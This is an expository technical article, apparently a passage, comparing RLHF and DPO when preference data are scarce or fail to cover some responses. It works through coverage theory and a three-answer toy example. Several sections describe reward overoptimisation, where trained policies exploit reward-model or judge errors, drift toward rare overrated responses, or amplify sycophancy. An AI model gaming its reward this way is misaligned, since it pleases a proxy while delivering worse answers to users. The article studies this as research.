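# RLHF and DPO with limited or poorly covered preference data: why their statistical performance differs

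## The two objectives and what it means for data to cover the responses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are methods for training a language model on human judgements of its responses. Both start from the same records, each containing a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response an annotator preferred. RLHF fits a scoring function to these records and then trains the model to produce responses with high scores. DPO trains the model directly on the records, without a separate scoring function.

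*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO with a proof that it has the same optimum as RLHF, and several later authors described the two methods as equivalent. In practice they often produce models of different quality. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which using a reward model and fresh samples beats training on a fixed dataset. The proof is correct, but no real project can meet its requirements for data and training.

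### From comparisons to a reward

A language model can be treated as a policy, π(y|x), which gives the probability of response y given prompt x. Preference training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model already trained on example answers. Annotators see a prompt with two responses, often both sampled from π_ref, and pick the one they prefer. The preferred response, y_w, and the rejected one, y_l, form a preference pair.

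To learn anything general from the labels, both methods need an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison. It posits a true reward r*(x, y) for every response and sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The same probabilities arise if an annotator perceives each reward plus independent noise from a standard Gumbel distribution and picks the response with the larger total. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) takes this interpretation from the economics of choice. Real annotators disagree with one another,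 and their preferences can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Swamy and colleagues call the model unreasonable for data pooled across raters, but they use it for most of their analysis, as do most theoretical papers in this area.

RLHF estimates the reward by maximum likelihood. It looks for the function r that makes the observed labels most probable, which means minimising

L(r) = −average over pairs of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

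This is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

The loss depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those rewards doesn't change it. This ambiguity is harmless because, as Rafailov and colleagues show, two rewards that differ by a prompt-dependent constant imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Fixing the reward of one response removes the ambiguity, provided that chains of comparisons link the other responses to that one. If no chain links two responses, the data don't determine the difference between their rewards, which can affect the optimal policy.

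### The KL-regularized objective and its optimum

Once RLHF has a reward, it looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

with responses y sampled from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight where π_ref puts little. The coefficient β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, and a small β lets the policy move far. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having a penalty at all: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

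This problem has an exact solution. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it sums to Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), a quantity known as the partition function. Dividing by Z turns it into one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and so J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

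A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so the maximum is at π = π*. The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

Z is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which makes roughly 10^51 possible responses of ten tokens each. RLHF therefore approaches π* by trial and error. The current policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts probability towards those that score well after the penalty.

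DPO gets round the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the response. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains involves two policies whose probabilities anyone can compute. Any policy π therefore defines an implicit reward, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and DPO puts it into the loss that RLHF uses for its reward model:

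L_DPO(π) = −average over pairs of log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Training uses the policy and a frozen copy of the reference policy, which supplies the π_ref terms, but needs no reward model and no sampling of new responses. Each gradient step pushes the log-probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly.

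Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the substitution loses no generality, because every reward function has exactly one shifted version of the form β log(π/π_ref), as long as π_ref gives every response positive probability. Since π must sum to 1, the implicit rewards must satisfy Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) = 1, so raising the reward of one response requires lowering the reward of at least one other. An explicit reward model does not have this constraint.

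### Three responses and twenty pairs

For example, suppose the only prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the only possible responses are "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Vienna". The reference policy gives them probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01), their true rewards are (1, 0, 0), and β = 0.5.

The factor exp(r/β) is e², about 7.39, for the correct answer and 1 for the other two. The unnormalised weights are then 3.69, 0.49 and 0.01, Z is about 4.19, and π* is about (0.881, 0.117, 0.002). Its implicit rewards are 0.283, −0.717 and −0.717. Each is the true reward minus β log Z = 0.717, so the differences between them equal the differences between the true rewards.

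Suppose we collect twenty preference pairs by sampling both responses in each pair independently from π_ref. The probability that all forty draws miss "Vienna" is 0.99^40, or about 0.67. In about half of the pairs, both responses are the same, so the label carries no information. The typical dataset therefore has about ten useful comparisons, all between "Canberra" and "Sydney", and tells us nothing about "Vienna".

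### What the equivalence assumes

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard version of the equivalence. RLHF and DPO both attain the value of π* given infinite data, exact optimisation, a reward class that contains r* and a policy class that contains π*.

The derivation above maximised J over all probability distributions, so the simplest way to meet the condition on policies is to leave the policy class unrestricted. A real network, however, can represent only some distributions. When π* is not among them, or when the reward class does not contain r*, RLHF and DPO can produce different policies. Exact optimisation is also an idealisation, since PPO and gradient descent on the DPO loss both stop short of their optima.

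The usual claim that RLHF and DPO are equivalent requires more than infinite data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the learned reward must also be accurate for every prompt and every response (up to the harmless constant). Supervised learning guarantees accuracy only on average over the distribution that produced the data. A response with probability one in a million can have a reward error of 100 and add just 0.01 to the mean squared error, but a policy that comes to favour that response will be badly wrong.

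Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optima on any dataset, whatever its size or coverage, if the reward class and the policy class express the same set of reward functions, optimisation is exact, and the policy class contains the resulting optima. The toy case shows how this is compatible with the preceding claim. Comparisons of "Canberra" with "Sydney" determine only the reward difference between those two answers. RLHF can therefore assign "Vienna" any reward without worsening its fit, and DPO can assign it any probability below 1, provided the other two answers keep the right ratio. The two sets of solutions correspond exactly, but most of the solutions in them are bad. Which one a training run reaches depends on factors the theorem doesn't cover, such as limits on the reward model's output and how a network generalises to answers it has not seen.

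*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for a further condition, that the RLHF optimum must give the preferred response more probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail. If π_ref gives the better of two responses probability 0.01 and the worse one 0.99, then with the same β and a reward difference of 1, π* raises the better response only to about 0.07. But the identity that links reward differences to log-ratios holds whether or not π* ranks the pair correctly, and a DPO policy fitted to unlimited labels would also stop at about 0.07. RLHF and DPO therefore still share a target, and the condition seems to bear on whether that target is a good one. The paper also observes that the DPO gradient weakens as the policy moves away from the reference, which could leave training stuck early, but that is a failure of optimisation.

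### Measuring the loss: the suboptimality gap

We can compare the methods on finite data by their suboptimality gap, which is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one. If value includes the KL penalty, the gap is J(π*) − J(π), computed with the true reward, and equals β KL(π‖π*) by the identity derived earlier. Without the penalty, the gap is the best attainable expected reward minus the expected reward of π. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) define both gaps in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* and use the unpenalised one for their comparison, while noting that RLHF and DPO are both designed to reduce the penalised one.

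The choice of gap can reverse the ranking of two policies. In the toy case, π* has a penalised gap of zero by definition, but it answers wrongly 12% of the time, so its unpenalised gap is 0.119. A policy that always outputs "Canberra" has an unpenalised gap of zero and a penalised gap of 0.063. Comparing bounds from different papers therefore requires checking which gap each one bounds.

### Coverage

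Coverage describes how well the responses in the data represent those a policy would produce. It is based on the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where μ is the distribution that supplied the dataset's responses. If a policy produces a response fifty times as often as μ, an error on that response counts fifty times as much under the policy as it did in the fit. Song and colleagues take the standard case, where μ is π_ref, and state their definitions of coverage as bounds on the largest ratio.

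Global coverage requires one constant that works for every policy whatsoever:

max over x and y of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_glo, for all π.

A policy can put all its probability on the response least likely under π_ref, so C_glo is at least one over that response's probability under π_ref. In the toy case it is 1/0.01 = 100. For ten-token answers from Llama 3's vocabulary it is at least 10^51, because there are about 10^51 possible answers and at least one must have a probability of 10^−51 or less. For a language model's raw responses, C_glo is therefore finite but too large to be useful, unless the model class lets what is learned about one response carry over to others.

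KL-ball coverage imposes the bound only on policies that stay near the reference:

max over x and y of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_ε, for all π with KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε.

A policy inside the ball cannot concentrate its probability on "Vienna", because the divergence would be too large. With ε = 0.1, the largest ratio in the toy case is about 8. Widening the ball to ε = 0.33, just enough to include π*, raises it to about 17. The constant can still be large when ε is small, because the KL divergence weights each log-ratio by how often the policy produces the response. Song and colleagues note that the ratio for a response can reach exp(ε/π(y|x)). At ε = 0.1, a policy that gives a response 1% probability can therefore produce it about 22,000 times as often as the reference does.

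Single-policy coverage, or single-policy concentrability, concerns the optimal policy alone:

max over x and y of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C.

Here C is 0.881/0.50, or about 1.8. The reference policy already produces all the responses the best policy needs, and does so often. The same π_ref has a coverage constant of 100, 17 or 1.8, depending on which policies the learner has to guard against. Much of the theory is about which of these constants matters for each method. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without global coverage, while KL-ball coverage suffices for RLHF with a bounded reward model.

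Song and colleagues use "partial coverage" for the KL-ball condition, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, uses it for coverage of π* alone.

### Three ways to be short of data

A coverage constant describes the distribution a dataset is sampled from, but the dataset can have worse coverage than that distribution. In the toy case, π_ref covers "Vienna" with a constant of 100, yet about two-thirds of datasets with twenty pairs don't contain it. It would take about 150 pairs to have a 95% chance of including "Vienna" at least once. People use "limited data" to mean this problem and two others that have different solutions.

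One possible problem with preference data is having few pairs overall. The estimated reward then has random error, which shrinks at a predictable rate as more pairs are collected from the same source.

Preference data can also have too few labels per pair. Long responses rarely recur, so even a dataset of a million pairs may have only one label for each. A single label shows which response won, but not whether it would win 73% of the time or 99%. Suppose ten annotators compare "Canberra" with "Sydney". If seven choose Canberra, the estimated reward difference is 0.85, close to the true value of 1. If nine do, the estimate is 2.2. There is about a 4% chance that all ten do, in which case the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

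Responses that never appear are the hardest case, because no quantity of pairs or labels on other responses need help. A formula in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows how this differs from a low count. With the true preference probabilities in place of noisy labels, DPO picks the implicit reward that minimises

Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL(true preference probability ‖ fitted preference probability),

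where n counts the comparisons of y with y′. A rare pair has a small weight, and if the model can represent the true reward, a small weight is enough to get that pair right. A pair with n = 0 drops out of the sum, and the fit there can be anything.

Data on other responses can help estimate the value of a response the dataset lacks if the responses share features. Song and colleagues describe a setting where the reward is linear in known features, so comparisons among other responses can determine that value. The toy case rules this out by treating its three answers as unrelated. Real language models lie somewhere between these extremes, and nobody has a good way to measure where.

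### Where the two methods can part

With "Vienna" missing from the data, three differences of construction decide what each method does about it.

An RLHF reward model outputs a number, which practitioners routinely clip or normalise. DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio of probabilities. For "Vienna" it can rise to at most 0.5 × log 100, about 2.3, but it falls without limit as the policy's probability for that answer approaches zero.

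The methods also evaluate the KL penalty on different responses. RLHF averages the log-ratio over the responses the current policy produces, so the penalty rises if "Vienna" becomes common. DPO computes log-ratios only for responses in its dataset. Raheja and Pochhi describe its penalty as implicit, meaning it applies at the optimum but not during the training that leads there. If the twenty pairs lack "Vienna", the DPO loss does not include its probability, which changes only because the three probabilities must sum to 1.

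Finally, unlike DPO, RLHF samples new responses throughout training, but these samples add no new human judgements. When the policy produces "Vienna", a reward model scores that answer after being fitted to the same twenty pairs, none of which includes it.

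## How errors in a learned reward reach the RLHF policy

Suppose the reward model fitted to those twenty pairs correctly scores "Canberra" at 1 and "Sydney" at 0, but scores "Vienna" at 3 when it should be 0. Nothing in the data contradicts the 3. The model still does very well on the usual tests. Its mean squared error under π_ref is only 0.01 × 3² = 0.09. On fresh pairs sampled from π_ref, excluding those whose answers are equally good, it picks the better answer 98% of the time, because few of those pairs compare "Canberra" with "Vienna".

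RLHF then optimises against these scores with β = 0.5. The factors exp(r/β) are 7.39, 1 and 403, the unnormalised weights are 3.69, 0.49 and 4.03, and the policy becomes about (0.450, 0.060, 0.491). Nearly half its answers are now "Vienna". Its expected true reward falls from the reference policy's 0.50 to 0.45, while its expected learned reward rises from 0.53 to 1.92.

Other values of β give the following results with the same faulty reward model:

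| β | KL from π_ref | Probability of "Vienna" | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 1.74 | 0.49 | 1.92 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 4.45 | 0.98 | 2.97 | 0.02 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table, while the true reward rises and then collapses. This pattern is called overoptimisation. With a strong penalty, training mostly moves probability from "Sydney" to "Canberra", and the reward model ranks those two answers correctly. As the penalty weakens, more probability moves to the one answer that the reward model scores too highly.

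The harm also grows abruptly with the size of the error, because the policy weights each answer by an exponential of its score. At β = 0.5, the true reward is still 0.78 when "Vienna" is scored at 2, but it falls to 0.11 when the score is 4. The policy becomes worse than the reference once the score passes about 2.9.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three responses, the rarest of which has probability 0.02. The flawed reward correlates positively with true quality under the starting policy, but RLHF still moves probability to the rare bad response. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) extends the point to groups of responses. When the KL penalty is weak, a few rare completions with extreme scores can determine whether training makes a trait more or less common.

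### From reward error to policy loss

Write r̂ for the learned reward, Ĵ for the KL-penalised objective with r̂ in place of r*, and π̂ for the policy that maximises Ĵ. Adding and subtracting terms splits the penalised suboptimality gap into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximises Ĵ. Each outer bracket compares two objectives at the same policy, so the KL terms cancel and only the reward error e = r̂ − r* remains. Dropping the middle bracket gives

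J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e].

Song and colleagues build their analysis of both RLHF and DPO on this inequality. According to it, the learned policy can suffer from two kinds of reward error: overrating responses that the learned policy produces, and underrating responses that the optimal policy produces. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out.

In the toy case, the right-hand side is 3 × (0.491 − 0.002), or 1.47, and the true gap is 1.14. The two differ by the bracket we dropped. Applying the previous section's identity to Ĵ shows that this bracket equals −β KL(π*‖π̂), which is −0.33 here.

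The inequality involves errors under π̂ and π*, but fitting a reward model only controls errors under the distribution that supplied the data. Reweighting connects them. Taking that distribution to be π_ref,

E_π̂[|e|] = E_π_ref[(π̂/π_ref) · |e|] ≤ C · E_π_ref[|e|] ≤ C · √(E_π_ref[e²]),

where C is the largest value of π̂/π_ref. This is where the coverage coefficient enters. The term for π* works the same way, with its own ratio. For "Vienna" the ratio is 49, and it turns a mean absolute error of 0.03 into one of 1.47. The last step, from the mean absolute error to the root mean square, loosens the bound by another factor of ten in this example. Theorists accept that loss because the standard results on fitting a reward model control the squared error.

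Preference labels contain information only about reward differences, so the full proof applies the same reweighting to pairs, with one response from π* and the other from π̂. Song and colleagues cite a result that the mean squared error of these differences falls as 1/N, where N is the number of preference pairs. The gap therefore shrinks as C/√N, and if C doubles, keeping the same guarantee requires four times as many pairs.

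Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) note in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that bounds of this type usually include a constant factor exponential in the largest possible reward. This factor arises because, when one response nearly always wins, a label barely distinguishes a large reward difference from a very large one.

### What a bounded reward guarantees

Suppose that clipping keeps r̂ between −R′ and R′. Song and colleagues prove that the RLHF policy then satisfies KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β. Since π̂ = π_ref exp(r̂/β)/Z, taking logarithms and averaging over the responses of π̂ gives

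KL(π̂‖π_ref) = E_π̂[r̂]/β − log Z.

Here Z is the average of exp(r̂/β) under π_ref. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality log Z is at least E_π_ref[r̂]/β. Hence

KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≤ (E_π̂[r̂] − E_π_ref[r̂])/β ≤ 2R′/β,

because two averages of a number between −R′ and R′ differ by at most 2R′. (The published proof puts both expectations under the learned policy, which would make the difference zero. This is a misprint.)

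The lemma also has a more intuitive proof. If the penalty β KL(π̂‖π_ref) were larger than the gain in learned reward, π_ref would score higher than π̂ on Ĵ. This proof requires only that π̂ score at least as well as π_ref on Ĵ, so it still applies when PPO optimises Ĵ imperfectly.

With the KL under control, KL-ball coverage can do its work. The theorem of Song and colleagues takes a ball of radius 2R′/β, with coverage constant C_ε, and a reward model whose mean squared error under π_ref is at most ε_r. It concludes that

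J(π*) − J(π̂) = O(C_ε √ε_r).

The result matters most when π_ref gives some response zero probability. Global coverage then fails, but KL-ball coverage can still hold, because any policy that gives that response positive probability has infinite KL from π_ref and lies outside every ball. RLHF with a bounded reward never produces that response, while DPO can.

The theorem guarantees much less than it appears to for a language model, which gives every response some positive probability. The ratio π̂/π_ref equals exp(r̂/β)/Z. The numerator is at most exp(R′/β) and Z is at least exp(−R′/β), so the ratio can be as large as exp(2R′/β). With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, this bound is e^20, or about 4.9 × 10^8.

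A policy can come close to this limit. Suppose one response scores 1 and π_ref produces it once in ten billion samples, while every other response scores −1. The trained policy then gives that response about 4.6% of the time, roughly 460 million times as often as π_ref does, even if its high score is an error.

If the true reward also lies between −1 and 1, no reward error can exceed 2, so the gap is at most 4 even without any data. With C_ε at 4.9 × 10^8, the theorem gives a bound below 4 only if the mean squared reward error is below about 7 × 10^−17. If the error is 1/N after N comparisons, that would take more than 10^16 comparisons, so the guarantee is useless even though it is finite.

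In the toy case, KL-ball coverage hardly differs from global coverage at the radius the theorem needs. Even if the reward model's scores never go beyond ±1, the radius at β = 0.5 is 4, and a policy inside that ball can answer "Vienna" 93% of the time, so the coverage constant is 93, compared with 100 for global coverage. If scores can reach 3, the radius is 12 and the ball contains every policy.

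Song and colleagues acknowledge the problem and assume C_ε is reasonably small. They also conjecture that covering π* alone is not enough for RLHF with a KL penalty. The toy case suggests why, since the policy still ends up choosing Vienna even though the single-policy constant is only 1.8.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that such failures come from poor use of the available information rather than from missing information, since pessimistic algorithms can work with coverage of π* alone.

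The bound improves when reward errors are small. Zhao and colleagues show that the penalised gap is at most (1/β) E[e²], where the expectation is under the optimal policy for some reward between r* and r̂. Because the error is squared, the number of comparisons needed for a gap of δ can grow as 1/δ instead of 1/δ². Under KL-ball coverage, Zhao and colleagues need on the order of C_ε/(βδ) comparisons, compared with C_ε²/δ² in the theorem of Song and colleagues, but the procedure of Zhao and colleagues collects a second batch of labels from a partly trained policy. The squared bound is tighter roughly when errors are smaller than β. For an error of 3 at β = 0.5, it can be as high as 8.8, much worse than the 1.47 from the simpler inequality.

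If the learned reward is unbounded, even a tiny KL from π_ref may not protect against its errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose an error above t has probability 1/t² under π_ref. A policy can raise the total probability of responses with such errors to 1/√t. This adds at least √t to its expected learned reward, but the KL is only about 1.5 log(t)/√t. As t grows, the expected learned reward goes to infinity and the KL goes to zero, while true quality barely changes.

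By contrast, the paper proves that weakening the penalty raises true quality when the errors are light-tailed. The reward models it tested looked light-tailed, so the heavy-tailed result is more a warning about future reward sources than a description of existing ones.

### Measuring overoptimisation

It is impractical to have human annotators judge every checkpoint of every training run, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in their place. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

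They used two forms of optimisation, PPO and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With d = √KL(π‖π_ref), the gain in gold score followed

- d(a − b log d) for PPO,
- d(a − b d) for best-of-n,

where a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n formula came from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000.

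More preference data delayed and reduced the fall in the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxy reward models did little better than chance, whatever their size. Collecting four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training for four epochs on the same data didn't change it, because repetition adds no information about responses.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, because the score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They warn that this result may depend on their hyperparameters. Similarly, in the table for "Vienna", changing β moves the policy to a different point on the curve but leaves the reward error the same.

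A KL penalty is still useful. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found that RLHF with this penalty stayed stable in experiments where a variant with no reference policy overoptimised badly on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Very tight limits on the size of each PPO update did not prevent that variant from overoptimising.

Simple noise in the proxy reward does not explain why the true reward falls instead of levelling off. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, so the true reward rises less than the proxy. If the noise and the true reward have the same variance, the true reward rises half as much on average. It never falls in this model, so a fall requires errors with more structure, such as a large overestimate on responses that were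 rare in the data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the link to dataset size that the 2022 experiments left vague. Their theory gives each response an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, so that knowledge of one response reveals nothing about another. The best of m such responses beats the average by about σ√(2 log m). M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and outside those a policy can only guess. A limit K on the KL divergence separately caps the gain at σ√(2K). Together,

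gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of responses that suit a given prompt.

This ceiling applies to any method that turns comparisons into a policy, including DPO. It also means that the useful distance from π_ref grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Even with p = 1, 300,000 comparisons support a KL of about 13. The bounded-reward lemma allows a KL of up to 20 at R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, so a policy can satisfy the lemma's bound and still move well beyond what its data can support.

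To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for one in √M and 57.1% for one in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that proxy, but the tests on the two larger proxies favoured √(log M).

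The pattern held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones. It also held when best-of-n was replaced with direct reweighting by the exponential of the reward, the formula for the RLHF optimum. The conditions were still favourable, since the experiment used the gold model to choose the best stopping point, which a real project can't do, and involved neither human labels nor a trained policy. It also added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the curve doesn't show what happens when there are few comparisons per prompt.

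The lower-bound proof uses a proxy that avoids overoptimisation by scoring every response at its expected true reward given the data. A policy's expected reward under this proxy always equals its expected true reward, so optimising the proxy harder never lowers expected true reward. In the toy case, this proxy would score "Vienna" at whatever reward we expected before seeing any labels. A reward model fitted by maximum likelihood lacks this guarantee, because its score for an unseen response depends on how the network happens to generalise.

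Policies trained against current reward models show the same rise and fall. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a peak and then a sustained decline when GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, optimises a Bradley–Terry reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from a grading rubric. On medical questions from outside the training distribution, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept climbing to 72%.

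Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) provide the most direct evidence that ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained story-writing policies with online DPO, which samples new pairs from the current policy and uses a learned judge to label them. The judge's errors on new responses therefore reach the policy much as reward errors do in RLHF. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes.

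On human-written stories, smaller judges that reasoned before each verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than those that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the judge that answered immediately produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold judge.

The gold rating of a policy trained with one 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with the same model before any judge training was rated 542. More accurate checkpoints of a single judge also did not always train better policies, since one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%.

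These numbers depend heavily on the gold judge, which answers without reasoning and may favour similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of outputs, it chose the output of the policy trained by the immediate-answer judge in 42, close to the 40 expected by chance. In one configuration, 94% of the outputs at the peak of the gold rating began with the same line, so the policy may have been exploiting the gold judge too.

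In the same experiments, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 with an immediate-answer judge raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122, so a small β is not always dangerous. If the judge is reliable on the responses that training produces, a strong penalty mostly limits real improvement.

### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimisation also occurs in DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses. The losses were DPO's logistic loss, IPO's squared loss around a fixed margin, and SLiC's hinge loss. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

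For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse while their KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once. IPO deteriorated less than the other two losses, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no overoptimisation. The PPO formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in √KL fitted them about equally well, so the fit isn't evidence for that formula over the quadratic.

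The decomposition explains why dropping the reward model does not eliminate reward error. A DPO policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so the inequality holds with the implicit reward in place of r̂. Song and colleagues use this inequality to show that DPO's gap is O(C_glo √ε_r) under global coverage. The lemma about bounded rewards does not carry over to DPO, because its log-ratios are not clipped.

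For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little or no relation to the training loss or to the implicit reward's accuracy on held-out preference pairs. Held-out accuracy was a similarly poor guide for separate reward models. Response length explained part of the decline in win rate, because the implicit rewards of weaker models correlated more strongly with length. But when the experimenters added a correction for length, the win rate still rose and then fell.

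The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) takes these results as a sign that overoptimisation is intrinsic to learning from preferences. The similar curves do suggest that both methods have less reliable information as they move away from the data, but the curves can have different causes. RLHF samples overrated responses during training and reinforces them. DPO with a fixed dataset doesn't sample responses during training, so if a response absent from the data gains probability, the cause must be the loss or the way the network generalises.

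## How DPO can move probability to responses the data never tested

Suppose we collect thousands of comparisons of "Canberra" with "Sydney", enough to establish that "Canberra" wins 73% of the time, but still none that include "Vienna". The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of "Canberra" and "Sydney" differ by 1. With β = 0.5, this makes "Canberra" about 7.5 times as likely as "Sydney". The loss requires nothing else, so every policy of the form

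(0.883(1 − s), 0.117(1 − s), s)

fits the data equally well. Here s is the probability of "Vienna", which can take any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

| Probability of "Vienna" | DPO loss | True reward | KL from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.582 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.582 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.582 | 0.44 | 1.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.582 | 0.09 | 3.85 |

The top row is π*. Once s passes about 0.43, the policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy, and the loss does not reflect this.

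The DPO loss depends on the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses only through their ratio, so multiplying both by the same factor doesn't change it. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination, and *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one equation with two unknowns. In an example from *C-3DPO*, the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, and the loss is lowest when the preferred response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper misprints the last figure as 0.0002.) Both probabilities can therefore fall arbitrarily close to zero without changing the loss, although they can rise only until they sum to 1.

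The same comparisons also leave a reward model's score for "Vienna" undetermined. But if clipping keeps every score between −1 and 1, the worst case is a score of 1 for "Vienna", 0 for "Canberra" and −1 for "Sydney". The unnormalised weights are then 0.074, 0.50 and 0.066, so the RLHF policy answers "Vienna" about 11.5% of the time. Its true reward is 0.78, still well above the reference policy's 0.50.

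This protection depends heavily on the score range and β. If scores can reach ±2, the cap on "Vienna" rises from 11.5% to 88%. If scores stay within ±1 but β falls to 0.1, the cap rises to 99.8%.

### What the coverage theorems establish

Song and colleagues prove a theorem about the gap in the loss. If the reference policy π_ref gives some response zero probability, global coverage fails. A DPO policy can then have a tiny mean squared reward error under π_ref but an infinite KL divergence from π_ref, so its penalised value J is minus infinity.

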